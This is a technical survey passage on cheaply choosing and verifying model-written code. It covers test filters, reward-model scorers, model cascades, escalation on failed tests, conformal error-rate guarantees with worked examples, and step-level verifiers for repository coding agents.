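The filter also relies on trusted tests, and anyone who has them could run the full suite on the programs that pass the filter instead of scoring them. This should be as accurate as running the full suite on every program, since a program that fails any trusted test is wrong anyway. Orlanski and colleagues leave this option to future work. A filter made of generated tests would be riskier because it could remove correct programs before they are scored.

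### Which check should go first

The best order depends on what each check costs and how many candidates it removes. Suppose check A costs a per candidate and removes a share r of them, while check B costs b and removes a share s, regardless of the order. Running A first costs a + (1 − r)b per candidate, and running B first costs b + (1 − s)a. A should therefore go first when

a/r < b/s.

On CodeContests, running ten tests took about 8 milliseconds per program and removed at least 90% of the programs, so a/r is about 9. The scorer took about 44 milliseconds per program on hardware of similar price. If it discarded the lower-scoring half, b/s would be about 89, so the tests should clearly go first.

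Coding agents often use the opposite order, scoring attempts before testing them, because running a project's tests can take minutes. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a common workflow for choosing among 16 attempts. A scorer reads every attempt and keeps half. The project's existing tests and some generated tests then narrow these down, and the scores decide among the rest. But the record of one attempt can be tens of thousands of tokens long. For DeepSWE-Preview, a 32-billion-parameter agent, the scorer read about 827,000 tokens per task, nearly as many as the agent used to make all 16 attempts.

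Han and colleagues replaced the first step with a filter that uses the hidden states the agent had already computed while working. The filter compares them with stored states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed attempts at other tasks, favours attempts closer to the successes, and combines this comparison with a small trained probe. The scorer then reads only the attempts that remain after the tests. The total tokens used for checking fell from 1,035,000 to 392,000 per task, while the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved rose from 59.3% to 60.1%.

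Most of the saving probably comes from running the scorer last rather than from the quality of the filter. A rule that kept the eight attempts with the fewest steps solved 58.4% of tasks. For another agent, R2EGym-32B, that rule solved 47.6%, compared with 47.7% for the hidden-state filter. Even a random half of the 16 attempts contained a correct one 93% of the time when at least one attempt was correct, compared with 98% for the filter. The comparison counts only tokens, not the time spent running tests.

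### Adding the score to the test results

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, combined the two signals for an agent based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The agent made 26 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, and the system chose one as follows:

1. A 14-billion-parameter scorer reads the record of each attempt and its final code change, known as a patch. Its score m is a normalised P(True), with "yes" and "no" as the possible answers.
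2. The system keeps the n attempts with the highest scores.
3. It runs the project's existing tests on these and keeps the patches that pass the most.
4. A second agent, trained to write tests, produces new tests for the reported bug. Let t be the number of new tests that a patch passes.
5. The system submits the patch with the highest t + m.

Because t is a whole number and m lies between 0 and 1, the scorer in step 5 only breaks ties. If two patches both pass seven tests and have scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the first wins by 7.9 to 7.6. A patch that passed eight tests would beat both, unless step 2 had already removed it for a low score.

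| How the system chooses | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Scorer alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Scorer and the project's existing tests | 47.4% |
| Scorer, existing tests and generated tests | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice among the 26 | 64.4% |

Each signal alone closes less than a third of the gap between a single attempt and a perfect choice, but combined they close just over half of it.

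Combining scores with tests works because they fail for different reasons. The tests often left the leading candidates tied, because on most tasks fewer than 20% of the generated tests gave different results for the top correct and incorrect patches. On a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

The scorer gives almost every patch a different number, so it can break ties, but it gives too much weight to what the agent wrote about its own work, which does not affect test results. When Jain and colleagues trained a scorer on the patches alone, the share of tasks solved fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one wrong attempt that the scorer accepted, it gave the most weight to passages where the agent said the fix worked.

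More than half of the improvement over the scorer alone came from the project's existing tests, which no model has to write. The quality of the generated tests also mattered. The combination solved 51.0%, but only 48.8% when the generated tests came from Agentless, an older system that does not explore the project while writing tests. Removing step 2 lowered the result from 51.0% to 49.8%, probably because bad tests could then promote patches that the scorer had rated poorly.

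Adding tests can also help more than adding attempts. Going from 16 attempts to 21 raised the share of problems solved from 47.6% to 48.4%, while running the test-writing agent five more times instead raised it to 49.3%.

### Newer scorers that need no tests

Scorers have improved since then. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, and used it to choose among 32 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task.

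| Method of choosing | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Older scorer (SWE-Gym) | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| Generated tests (DeepSWE) | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-RM | 62.0% | 74.6% |

On these attempts, a good scorer beat generated tests by 7 points for both models, possibly in part because it can read whole attempts. Most earlier scorers were limited to 32,000 tokens, and only 12.5% of the attempts were that short. Extending SWE-RM's limit from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens raised the result for Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.4% to 74.4%.

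AUROC would not have predicted this gain. On Qwen3-Coder-Flash's attempts, the SWE-Gym scorer had an AUROC of 0.776 and SWE-RM had 0.783, yet choosing with SWE-RM solved 10.8 percentage points more tasks. A scorer can raise its AUROC partly by recognising easy tasks, but this doesn't help it choose between attempts at the same task. If one wrong attempt gets the highest score, the task fails, however well the other attempts are ranked. AUROC is therefore more useful for deciding whether to test a single program than for picking the best of 32.

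Shum and colleagues did not combine SWE-RM's scores with tests when choosing among attempts, so it is unclear how much tests would add there. They did combine the two as feedback for training an agent, which solved 54.8% of tasks with both signals and 51.8% with tests alone. This suggests that neither signal made the other redundant.

A scorer can improve further by searching the project's code. In *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a 9-billion-parameter model writes questions about a patch, searches the code for answers, and then judges the patch without running it. Its AUROC on SWE-bench Verified attempts was 0.810, compared with 0.667 for the DeepSWE scorer and 0.643 for the *R2E-Gym* scorer. But the model also reads a known correct fix, so it suits training, where such fixes exist, better than a pipeline handling a new bug.

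For short programs, a scorer's main advantage is speed. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared its 8-billion-parameter scorer with CURE, which picks the program that passes the most generated tests. Each method chose among eight programs written by ReasonFlux-Coder-7B. Their accuracy was similar, but the scorer took 0.31 seconds per problem and CURE took 3.20. CURE spent about two thirds of its time writing the tests, so faster test execution alone would not close the gap.

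CodeScaler's AUROC was 0.879, and its top choice was correct 79.8% of the time. Both results come from programs written during training on DeepCoder, the problem set that also supplied the scorer's training pairs, so the figures may be lower on new problems.

### Escalating to a larger model

A cascade gives each task to a small model first and passes on only those that the small model seems to have failed. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Cascading for Code*, used generated tests to make that decision:

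1. The smallest model writes k programs and k sets of tests, which together contain N test lines.
2. For each program, the system counts the test lines it passes, n. Among those lines, it finds the one that the most programs pass, and calls that number of programs v.
3. The program's score is n × v, which can be at most N × k.
4. If the best score is at least θ × N × k, the system returns that program. Otherwise the next larger model starts again from step 1.
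5. The largest model's best program is final, whatever its score.

Suppose five programs face 20 test lines. The best program passes 18 lines, and four of the five programs pass one of those lines. The score is 18 × 4 = 72 out of 100, which is below the threshold of θ = 0.9, so the task goes to a larger model. If one of the 18 lines had been easy enough for all five programs to pass, the score would have been 18 × 5 = 90 and the system would have stopped. The factor v, which is 4 in the first case and 5 in the second, is meant to show that a test is sound, but a single trivial line can maximise it.

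The best threshold was usually 0.9 or 1.0. Weaker models needed lower thresholds on MBPP, whose descriptions contain no worked examples to copy into the tests.

The experiments used three families of models that are now old: CodeGen, WizardCoder and WizardCoder-Python. Savings ranged from 70% for CodeGen on HumanEval to −1.6% for WizardCoder on introductory APPS problems, where the smallest model solved only 3.9% of tasks, so running it was usually wasteful. The abstract gives an average saving of 26%, but the eight reported figures average 24.4%. The savings are measured against the average single-model set-up with similar accuracy. That average includes poorly chosen set-ups, so a team that had already tuned its single model would save less.

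A simple condition shows when a cascade can save anything. Let S be the cost of the small model's stage, B the cost of the big model's stage, and q the share of tasks that end with the small model. The cascade costs S + (1 − q)B per task, which is less than B only if

q > S/B.

In the paper's estimates, the 34-billion-parameter WizardCoder-Python cost about 10.5 times as much per token as the 7-billion one. If the small model writes five programs and five equally long sets of tests, they cost about 95% as much as one program from the big model. The small model would then have to settle about 95% of the tasks on its own for the cascade to cost less than asking the big model once per task. The cascade looks much better if the big model would also have written several programs and tests.

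### Escalating only when a trusted test fails

A pipeline with trusted tests can use test failures to decide when to escalate, without a score or threshold. In *Escalate on Failure*, Hudes (2026) ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a workstation to attempt the 225 exercises of Aider Polyglot, a benchmark in six programming languages. The model had up to four quick attempts at each exercise and saw the test output after each failure. If all four failed, it switched to its slower reasoning mode for up to four more. It stopped once an attempt passed.

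| Schedule | Runs | Exercises solved | Median time to a passing solution | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quick attempts | 1 | 205 | 10.3 s | 2 h 07 min |
| Four quick, four reasoning | 3 | 215–217 | 10.9–12.5 s | 2 h 17 min – 2 h 44 min |
| Two quick, four reasoning | 2 | 216–220 | 12.8–13.9 s | 3 h 11 min – 3 h 16 min |
| Four quick, two reasoning, two by a second model | 2 | 219 | 11.5–12.8 s | 3 h 26 min – 3 h 39 min |

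Switching the model to reasoning solved more of the remaining exercises than giving it more quick attempts. In the baseline run, 27 exercises were still unsolved after four quick attempts, and six more quick attempts solved 7 of them. In the two runs with a second model, two reasoning attempts by the first model solved 20 of the 28 remaining exercises in one run and 14 of 25 in the other. The second model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, then solved only two more in the first of these runs and five more in the second. Starting a fresh conversation when the model switched to reasoning may also have helped. The two runs that did this after four quick attempts solved 222 and 219 exercises in total.

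Escalation therefore solved more exercises but did not reach a solution faster. The median time hardly changed because about three quarters of the exercises were solved within two attempts, before any escalation. The median also includes only solved exercises, so solving more hard ones adds slow times. In the first run with four quick and four reasoning attempts, the extra 11 exercises took 26 more minutes, or about 2.4 minutes each.

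An earlier run with reasoning on every attempt took over 14 hours to complete the benchmark, with a median time of 2.5 minutes, and solved 85.8% of exercises in two attempts. Using failed tests to decide when to reason avoided most of that time.

Hudes chose the schedules using the same exercises and ran the baseline only once. It also used the same tests to guide the model and to grade it, so these results are closer to pass@8 than to pass@1.

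An agent without trusted tests can at least check that its own test detects the change it made. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran each test on the project with and without the patch. A test that passed both times added nothing to the patch's score. The system used this score, along with the project's own tests, to decide whether to stop or try another location or approach. With Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, it solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in 3.1 attempts on average. A system that always made eight attempts solved 46.8% and took about twice as many steps. The two systems also searched for repairs in different ways, so the improvement can't be attributed to the check alone.

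### What each arrangement saves and requires

| Arrangement | What it saves | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with tests, then rank | Most of the time spent on full testing | Some trusted tests; a trained scorer is optional |
| Filter with hidden states, then test | Tokens spent reading long attempts | An open-weight agent and records of past successes and failures |
| Add score and test results | Nothing directly; solves more tasks with the same attempts | A trained scorer, a way to run the project, and preferably existing tests |
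| Cascade with generated tests | Calls to the largest model | Several models, and a small one that solves a fair share of tasks |
| Escalate on a failed trusted test | Reasoning time on easy tasks | Trusted tests that run quickly; one model is enough |

A team with fast, trusted tests has little use for a trained scorer, because it can use the tests both to choose a program and to decide when to try harder. The scorer becomes more valuable when tests are slow, missing or written by a model. The evidence from *R2E-Gym* then supports using both the scorer and tests, although none of these studies tested whether this holds with a scorer as strong as SWE-RM.

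Choosing well also doesn't help when every candidate is wrong. In *R2E-Gym*, all 26 attempts were wrong on 35.6% of the tasks, but the system still submitted one. The combined score t + m is not a probability that the candidate is correct, so a pipeline would need a separate threshold, set on examples with known answers, to abstain on those tasks.

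## Can the share of wrong code that gets through be guaranteed?

A pipeline can guarantee a limit on the share of wrong programs among those it accepts, as long as new tasks resemble the ones used to set its score threshold. It sets the threshold by testing programs once, on a calibration set of tasks with thorough, trusted tests. For each new task, it computes only the score, without running the code, and abstains if the score is too low. Ravuri and, separately, Sharma and David measured error rates for their abstention thresholds, but did not provide a guarantee for new tasks.

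The user chooses a target error rate and a confidence level, such as at most 10% of accepted programs being wrong, with 90% confidence. The confidence level allows for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative calibration set. If many teams each drew their own set at random, at least 90% of them would get a threshold that meets the target.

The false discovery rate is the share of accepted programs that are wrong. In the earlier example of 100 programs, the gate let 70 through untested and 5 of them were wrong, a false discovery rate of about 7%. Those 5 were a quarter of all the wrong programs, so a gate with a low false discovery rate can still miss a sizable share of the errors.

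### A worked example

Suppose a model writes one program for each of 500 calibration tasks, and thorough tests show that 100 of the programs are wrong. The target is a 10% error rate with 90% confidence. Before looking at the results, the team picks four candidate thresholds. For each one it computes

F(e; n, 0.10),

the binomial probability of seeing e or fewer errors among n accepted programs if the true error rate were 10%. Four thresholds have four chances to pass by luck, so each needs a probability of at most 0.10/4 = 0.025. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, use the same test for answers to mathematics problems.

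| Accept if the score is at least | Accepted | Wrong | Error rate | Probability of so few errors | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 0.008 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 200 | 11 | 5.5% | 0.017 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 0.14 | No |
| 0.6 | 400 | 56 | 14.0% | Over 0.99 | No |

The team chooses 0.8, the lowest threshold that passes, and can expect to decline about 60% of new tasks. At 0.7 the observed error rate is also below 10%, but 300 programs are too few to rule out luck. With 2,000 calibration tasks in the same proportions, 0.7 would pass and the system would decline only 40%.

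Even a perfect score would have to decline some tasks. If the model's overall error rate μ is above the target α, the minimum share is

(μ − α) / (1 − α),

as Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, points out. Here that is 0.10/0.90, or 11%. So of the 60% that the system declines, 11 points are unavoidable, roughly 29 come from the score's imperfect ranking, and 20 come from the small calibration set.

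Strict targets need a lot of data. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% with 90% confidence takes 230 accepted programs, even if none of them is wrong. The calibration examples must also be independent. Five programs for the same task tend to fail together, so they provide less evidence than five programs for different tasks.

The score in the example has an AUROC of about 0.77, which is better than most token-probability scores achieve on code. A weaker score may not yield any usable threshold. Lee and colleagues tried two of a model's own confidence scores on mathematics answers, of which 4.3% were wrong. Both ranked answers better than chance, but neither produced a threshold that passed the test at any target from 0.5% to 2%. When they instead checked answers by having a model solve each problem again several times, the system accepted 76.1% of answers on average at a target of 1.5%.

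### Selective generation with fuzzed tests

Jeong, Kim and Park (2026), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, apply this idea to code. Their system works as follows:

1. **Make the tests.** A fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program random inputs and alters them to reach new parts of the code, runs each calibration task's reference solution and records the outputs. This gives at least 600 tests per task.
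2. **Label the programs.** The model writes a program for each task. The program counts as correct if it would pass a random fuzzed test with a probability of at least 1 − α, where α is 0.35 by default. The system runs tests until it is 95% confident of this, and labels the program wrong if 150 tests are not enough.
3. **Score the programs.** The default score is the average log-probability per token.
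4. **Search for a threshold.** The system sorts the programs by score and tries the middle score as the threshold. It computes an upper confidence limit on the error rate among programs that reach the threshold, then adds 5 percentage points for labelling mistakes. If the total is within the target, it tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. With n tasks, this takes about log₂ n steps.
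5. **Use the threshold.** On a new task, the system returns the program if its score is high enough, and "I don't know" if not.

The expected outputs come from a reference solution, so these tests avoid the wrong expected outputs that models often write. But this requires a correct solution to every calibration task. A company could use past tasks that its developers have already solved.

Let U be the limit that the search returns. The theorem is that, for any score, any test generator and any distribution of tasks,

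P(false discovery rate ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the random draw of calibration tasks and δ is 0.1 by default. If no threshold meets the target, U is simply higher than the target, and the guarantee covers only that higher figure. This happened with CodeLlama-13B, which solved only about 5% of the APPS problems.

The proof assumes that the tests that label a program are a fresh sample, drawn after the system has decided how many to run. If the same tests also decide when to stop, a wrong program has several chances to be labeled correct. For example, a program that passes 64% of tests counts as wrong, but it has a 4.4% chance of passing the first seven, which would be enough to label it correct. If it failed one of those, it could still earn the label on later tests. The allowance of 5 points would then be too small.

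The main experiments used GPT-4o and 50 random splits of each benchmark, with 80% of the tasks for calibration. Mercury is another set of Python problems.

| Benchmark | Target | Wrong, all programs | Wrong, accepted programs | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 30% | 43.1% | 22.4% | 33.7% |
| MBPP | 40% | 29.4% | 30.0% | 99.6% |
| HumanEval | 30% | 20.7% | 4.9% | 16.4% |
| Mercury | 30% | 17.0% | 16.5% | 99.8% |

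The average error rate was below the target on every benchmark. On MBPP and Mercury, GPT-4o already met the target without the method, so the system accepted almost everything. On APPS, the method cut the error rate by about half but declined two thirds of the tasks. With a perfect confidence score, it would have needed to decline only 19%.

GPT-4o also met the HumanEval target without help, yet the system declined 84% of the tasks because the calibration set was small. If 27 of about 130 calibration programs were wrong, the upper confidence limit on the error rate would be about 30%, and the allowance for labelling mistakes would raise it to 35%.

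Stricter targets quickly become expensive. DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on 23.4% of tasks before any selection:

| Target | Wrong, accepted programs | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23.3% | 99.5% |
| 25% | 18.3% | 77.8% |
| 20% | 13.2% | 51.5% |
| 15% | 4.3% | 7.6% |

The results were similar in other programming languages. With GPT-4.1 and a 30% target, the system accepted about half of the programs in C++, Java and JavaScript, and 22–23% of those accepted were wrong. In Perl, where the model made more mistakes, the system accepted 19% of the programs.

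A different score did much better. With GPT-3.5-Turbo on MBPP, it reduced the error rate from 49.1% to 14.5% while accepting 57.6% of the programs. However, half of this score is the share of extra fuzzed tests that the program passes, so using it requires trusted tests for every new task, which calibration was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What counts as correct

Under the default settings, a program that fails a third of its tests can still count as correct. On APPS, GPT-4o solved 48.3% of problems if its program had to pass every test, and 57.7% if passing 70% of them was enough. About one in six of the programs that met the looser standard therefore failed at least one test. One of the paper's examples, a program that finds the winner of a table-tennis contest, counts as correct when α is 0.3, although it misses some corner cases and most users would call it wrong.

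The loose standard also makes extra tests less useful. Seven passes in a row are enough to label a program correct, because a program that passes less than 65% of tests would pass seven in a row less than 5% of the time. For GPT-4o on APPS, a version with only 21 tests per task accepted 33.9% of programs, compared with 33.7% for the full version, although Jeong and colleagues argue that many fuzzed tests let the system accept more.

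The researchers recommend a small α for current models. It can't be zero, because no finite number of tests can show that a program would pass every possible test. Whatever the value of α, the guarantee covers only the inputs the fuzzer tends to produce. A bug that appears only on inputs the fuzzer rarely tries hardly affects the measured error rate.

### Declining whole tasks

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, ask whether a model can do a task at all, rather than whether a particular program is right. They measure a task's risk by H@k, the chance that k random programs for it are all wrong (one minus pass@k). By default k is 3, and the system should decline tasks with a risk above 0.2.

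For each new task, the model writes 64 programs and 64 tests. The system first filters the tests, because invalid inputs can make correct programs disagree. Given a negative position, for example, one correct Fibonacci program might raise an error, another return 0 and a third never finish. The system drops any test that crashes too many programs, then a limited number of the tests whose outputs vary most. It then groups the programs by their outputs on the remaining tests and declines the task if the largest group is too small or, in another version, if the semantic entropy is too high. Filtering raised the share of declined HumanEval tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B really could not solve from 44% to 73%.

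To set the thresholds, the system measures H@3 on calibration tasks with the benchmark's own tests. It treats each candidate set of thresholds as a hypothesis that the risk is too high, and keeps the ones for which it can reject that hypothesis, after correcting for the number of candidates. This general method is called Learn Then Test. The result is that, with 90% confidence,

average of (H@3 if accepted, 0 if declined) ≤ 0.2.

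This guarantee is much weaker than a limit on the false discovery rate, because declined tasks count as zero. A system that declined 80% of tasks could fail on every task it accepted and still meet the bound. Allowing three attempts weakens the guarantee further, because if H@3 is 0.2, any single program has about a 58% chance of being wrong. Zhou and colleagues describe the guarantee as if it applied to each accepted task, but the theorem limits only the average.

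Running the programs allowed the bound to be met with fewer abstentions. On MBPP, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had to decline about 30% of tasks when the score was the size of the largest group, and over 80% when it was perplexity. Calibration here removes the need for trusted tests on new tasks, but the programs still have to be run. Running 64 programs on 64 tests takes up to 4,096 runs per task.

The researchers also set the thresholds on MBPP and applied them to HumanEval. The table shows the share of declined tasks that were too hard for the model, with the largest group and the test filter.

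| Model | Calibrated on HumanEval | Calibrated on MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 72.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 73.3% | 40.6% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 91.7% | 91.5% |
| WizardCoder-33B | 61.4% | 72.1% |

The paper reports no significant drop in performance. That is fair for three of the models, but most of the tasks Qwen2.5-Coder declined after the change were ones it could do. Zhou and colleagues report that the risk on accepted tasks mostly stayed below the limit. The change was mild, however, because both benchmarks consist of short Python functions.

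### A guarantee for skipped tests

A guarantee can also apply directly to a gate that decides which programs to test. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation*, use such a gate to prepare calibration data. They sample many programs, test the ones with high uncertainty, and assume the rest are correct. They adapt the method from *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025), which combines AI-written labels with expert ones while limiting the number of mistakes.

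To choose the threshold, the system tests a random tenth of the programs. From these it estimates the share of all programs that are wrong but would skip testing, and adds a margin for sampling error. It then picks the threshold that skips the most tests while keeping the total within a limit. On MBPP, the limit had a large effect on the saving:

| Limit on wrong programs that skip testing | Test runs avoided |
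|---|---|
| 5% of all programs | 12.0% |
| 10% | 29.4% |
| 20% | 57.6% |
| 30% | 84.4% |

The saving at 5% is small partly because of the margin, which is

√(ln(2/γ) / 2h)

for h randomly tested programs and a failure probability γ. With γ at 0.01 and roughly 2,000 programs in the random sample, the margin is about 4 points, which leaves only 1 point for actual errors. The limits are also looser than they look, because they are shares of all programs. At the 10% limit, up to a third of the programs that skip testing could be wrong.

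The full system, RisCoSet, uses this data to give a different guarantee. It deletes uncertain parts of a program until the remaining fragment can, with high probability, be completed into a correct program. With the 10% limit, 82.9% of fragments met this condition, just above the guaranteed 81%, but RisCoSet had deleted half of the program's syntax tree on average.

### Deferring without a guarantee

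When a score falls below the threshold, a system can try to recover before it abstains. *When to Answer and When to Defer* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) proposes this for both code generation and classification tasks such as finding defects. For generation, the system would add a plan if the request is vague, look up documentation if the model lacks knowledge of a library, and split the task into smaller ones if it is too hard. If uncertainty stayed high, it would abstain.

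This is still mostly a design. The researchers have not yet built the recovery tools, and the adjustable threshold does not guarantee an error rate. They have, however, tested a rescaling method that gives extra weight to wrong programs. On MBPP+, it reduced the Brier score from 0.273 to 0.162 for DeepSeek-Coder-7B and from 0.220 to 0.172 for CodeLlama-7B. They also report over 70% accuracy when accepting 80% of programs. CodeLlama could not reach that if it solved only 46% of the tasks, as it did in their study of overconfident failure. Even if every correct program were accepted, at most 58% of the accepted programs would be correct. Either the figure excludes CodeLlama or the two experiments differed.

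### When the tasks change

Even when the average error rate is guaranteed, the rate can differ widely between kinds of task. In the worked example, the system accepted 200 programs and 11 were wrong. If 150 of those programs were for easy tasks, with 2 errors, and 50 were for hard tasks, with 9 errors, the error rate on hard tasks would be 18%, well above the 10% target. A user who asked only for hard tasks could then expect about 18% of the accepted programs to be wrong.

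The same thing happens to the whole system if its tasks become harder. The threshold of 0.8 accepted 47% of the right programs and 11% of the wrong ones. Suppose those shares stay the same, but half of the model's programs are now wrong instead of a fifth. The false discovery rate becomes

(0.5 × 0.11) / (0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.47) ≈ 19%.

The score separates right programs from wrong ones as well as before, yet the error rate is almost twice the target.

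Kotte measured this kind of failure on other structured tasks, including question answering and extracting names from text. Thresholds missed the target error rate in 14 of 16 cases when they were moved to a new dataset on which the model's overall error rate was above that target. Adjusting the threshold after each answer helped with gradual changes but not with these sudden ones. A monitor that was told whether each answer was right certified none of the 16 cases, which was the correct result.

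A team can't detect a rise in the error rate from the scores alone, so it has to keep testing a random sample of the programs the pipeline accepts. In the example, a sample of 100 would usually be enough to detect the rise from 10% to 19%. If the true error rate were still 10%, the sample would contain 17 or more errors only about 2% of the time. At 19%, it would contain that many about three times in four, and the team would know to recalibrate.

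## Does selective checking help coding agents that work on whole repositories?

Selective checking may slightly raise the share of tasks that coding agents solve, but the best evidence comes from having a model review the agent's next action, not from running tests. Blocking commands that were likely to fail saved tokens, but the agent solved fewer tasks. None of the experiments below used a confidence score to decide when an agent should run a project's test suite.

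### What changes when the model is an agent

An agent fixing a bug in a repository takes dozens of steps. It could check its work after any of them, but a slow test suite makes checking after every step impractical. False alarms also add up. A gate that interrupts 5% of good steps would interrupt a 46-step attempt about twice, even if every step were good.

Agents differ widely in how often they test. Lin and colleagues counted test runs in 7,745 recorded attempts at SWE-bench tasks and found an average of 8.8 per task. The average was 2.0 for GPT-5.2 in Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent program, and 18.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands, a larger one.

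Test results can fail to help because they miss the error or because the agent cannot fix it. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex usually got no warning, because their failed attempts had passed their own checks. OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B usually did get a warning, since only 11% of its failed attempts had passed its own checks, but it could not fix the problem. It solved 10% of tasks whether or not it could run tests freely, and did best when limited to one test run.

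Scoring an agent's confidence is also harder than scoring one program. Oh and colleagues distinguish the uncertainty of a single step from that of the whole attempt, which they write as

U(attempt) = U(task and request) + Σ [U(actionᵢ) + U(observationᵢ)],

summed over the steps. Averaging the agent's token probabilities covers only the actions. It also treats early doubt as a bad sign, although an agent that is unsure where a bug is may settle the matter by reading one file. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, Oh and colleagues used three such averaged scores to predict whether GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 would succeed. The AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.69.

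### Reviewing a few of the agent's actions

Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Verifier*, use a small model to decide which of an agent's actions need a second look. It works as follows:

1. The agent proposes its next action.
2. A 4-billion-parameter model reads the history of the attempt and scores the action from 0 to 1.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, the agent carries out the action.
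4. If not, the agent proposes alternatives, the small model scores them all, and the agent carries out the one with the highest score.

The check is therefore a model's judgement, made before the action takes effect. Test results are used only in the training data. The researchers took 500 successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, sampled alternative actions at each step and ran them. GPT-5.6 then scored the actions using the results, and the small model learned to predict both the results and the scores.

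The table shows the share of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks solved and the cost relative to an agent with no checks. The benchmark has known faults, but each comparison uses the same agent on the same tasks.

| What is checked | MiniMax-M2.7: solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 1.00× | 72.60% ± 0.53 | 1.00× |
| About 3.5% of steps, by the trained small model | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 1.09× | 74.27% ± 1.01 | 1.13× |
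| 8–13% of steps, by the untrained small model | 76.93% ± 1.21 | 1.20× | 73.60% ± 0.35 | 1.17× |
| Every step, by the untrained small model | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 2.26× | 72.53% ± 0.70 | 2.03× |
| Every step, by the agent's own model | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 3.35× | 72.67% ± 0.90 | 3.99× |
| Three whole attempts, by the agent's own model | 75.85% ± 0.87 | 3.50× | 74.30% ± 0.58 | 4.19× |

With MiniMax-M2.7, the trained model checked 3.43% of steps, or one or two per task, and the agent solved about nine more tasks than the baseline. This gain is not much larger than the spread between runs. If the ± figures are standard deviations over three runs, as they probably are, the gain is about 1.8 standard errors for MiniMax-M2.7 and 2.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With so few runs, neither would be statistically significant by the usual standard. It is encouraging that four versions of the small model all beat the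 baseline with both agents, but the four comparisons for each agent use the same baseline runs, so they are not independent.

The DeepSeek-V4-Flash result is a cleaner test than the MiniMax-M2.7 result. For MiniMax-M2.7, Zou and colleagues chose the thresholds on 202 tasks from the same benchmark, and they had trained the small model partly on that model's actions. They used a single fixed threshold of 0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and trained the small model on none of its actions.

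The costs exclude the small model, which the researchers assume runs locally for free. The model has to score every proposed action, though it sends only 3.43% of them for comparison. The best version calls it twice per action, once to write criteria and once to apply them. A team would need hardware to run the model, and each step would take a little longer.

The remaining cost comes from writing alternatives. Let x and y be the cost of the agent's input and output, c the share of steps checked, n the number of candidates, and α the price of rereading stored input as a share of the normal price. If attempts stay the same length, the cost is

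x[1 + αc(n − 1)] + y[1 + c(n − 1)].

If x is four times y, α is 0.2 and there are three candidates, checking 3.43% of steps should add only 2.5%. The measured increase was 9%, probably because the real prices were less favourable or because the checks came late in the attempts, when the agent has the most text to reread.

The choice of steps may matter more than their number. In a preliminary experiment, MiniMax-M2.7 compared five of its own candidate actions at selected steps. It solved 76.6% of tasks when it did this only in the closing phase of an attempt, which made up 4% of steps, and 75.0% when it did this at every fifth step. Checking every fifth step is the study's closest equivalent to a gate that ignores the confidence score. But each figure comes from one run, and the difference is eight tasks.

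Checking more steps could even lower the share of tasks solved. On the 202 tasks, one version of the trained model raised the share from 68.5% to 72.3% when it checked 0.47% of steps, but lowered it to 67.2% when it checked every step. Zou and colleagues suggest this happened because the small model learned from very different candidates, written by weak and strong models, while an agent's own alternatives often differ only slightly. MiniMax-M2.7 did worse when it knew that a verifier would choose among its proposals and had to make them diverse, solving only about 70% of the full set.

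### Blocking commands that are likely to fail

Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, built a gate that tries to stop an agent's commands before they fail. Their method, Speculative Uncertainty, works with closed models because it needs only the text that the agent writes. A small "draft" model, Qwen3-4B, reads that text and measures how surprising each token is:

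sₜ = −log q(yₜ | all earlier text),

where q is the draft model's probability for the token yₜ that the agent wrote. The name comes from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text to speed up a large one. Here the small model reads instead of writing.

The method also uses the draft model's entropy and the gap between the agent's token and the draft model's most likely token. It summarises the three measures over the last three steps, separately for the agent's reasoning and its commands. A logistic regression turns these summaries into a probability that the next command will run without an error. If the probability is too low, the gate blocks the command, adds a hint that the command would probably fail, and asks the agent for another. After a set number of retries, the system abstains.

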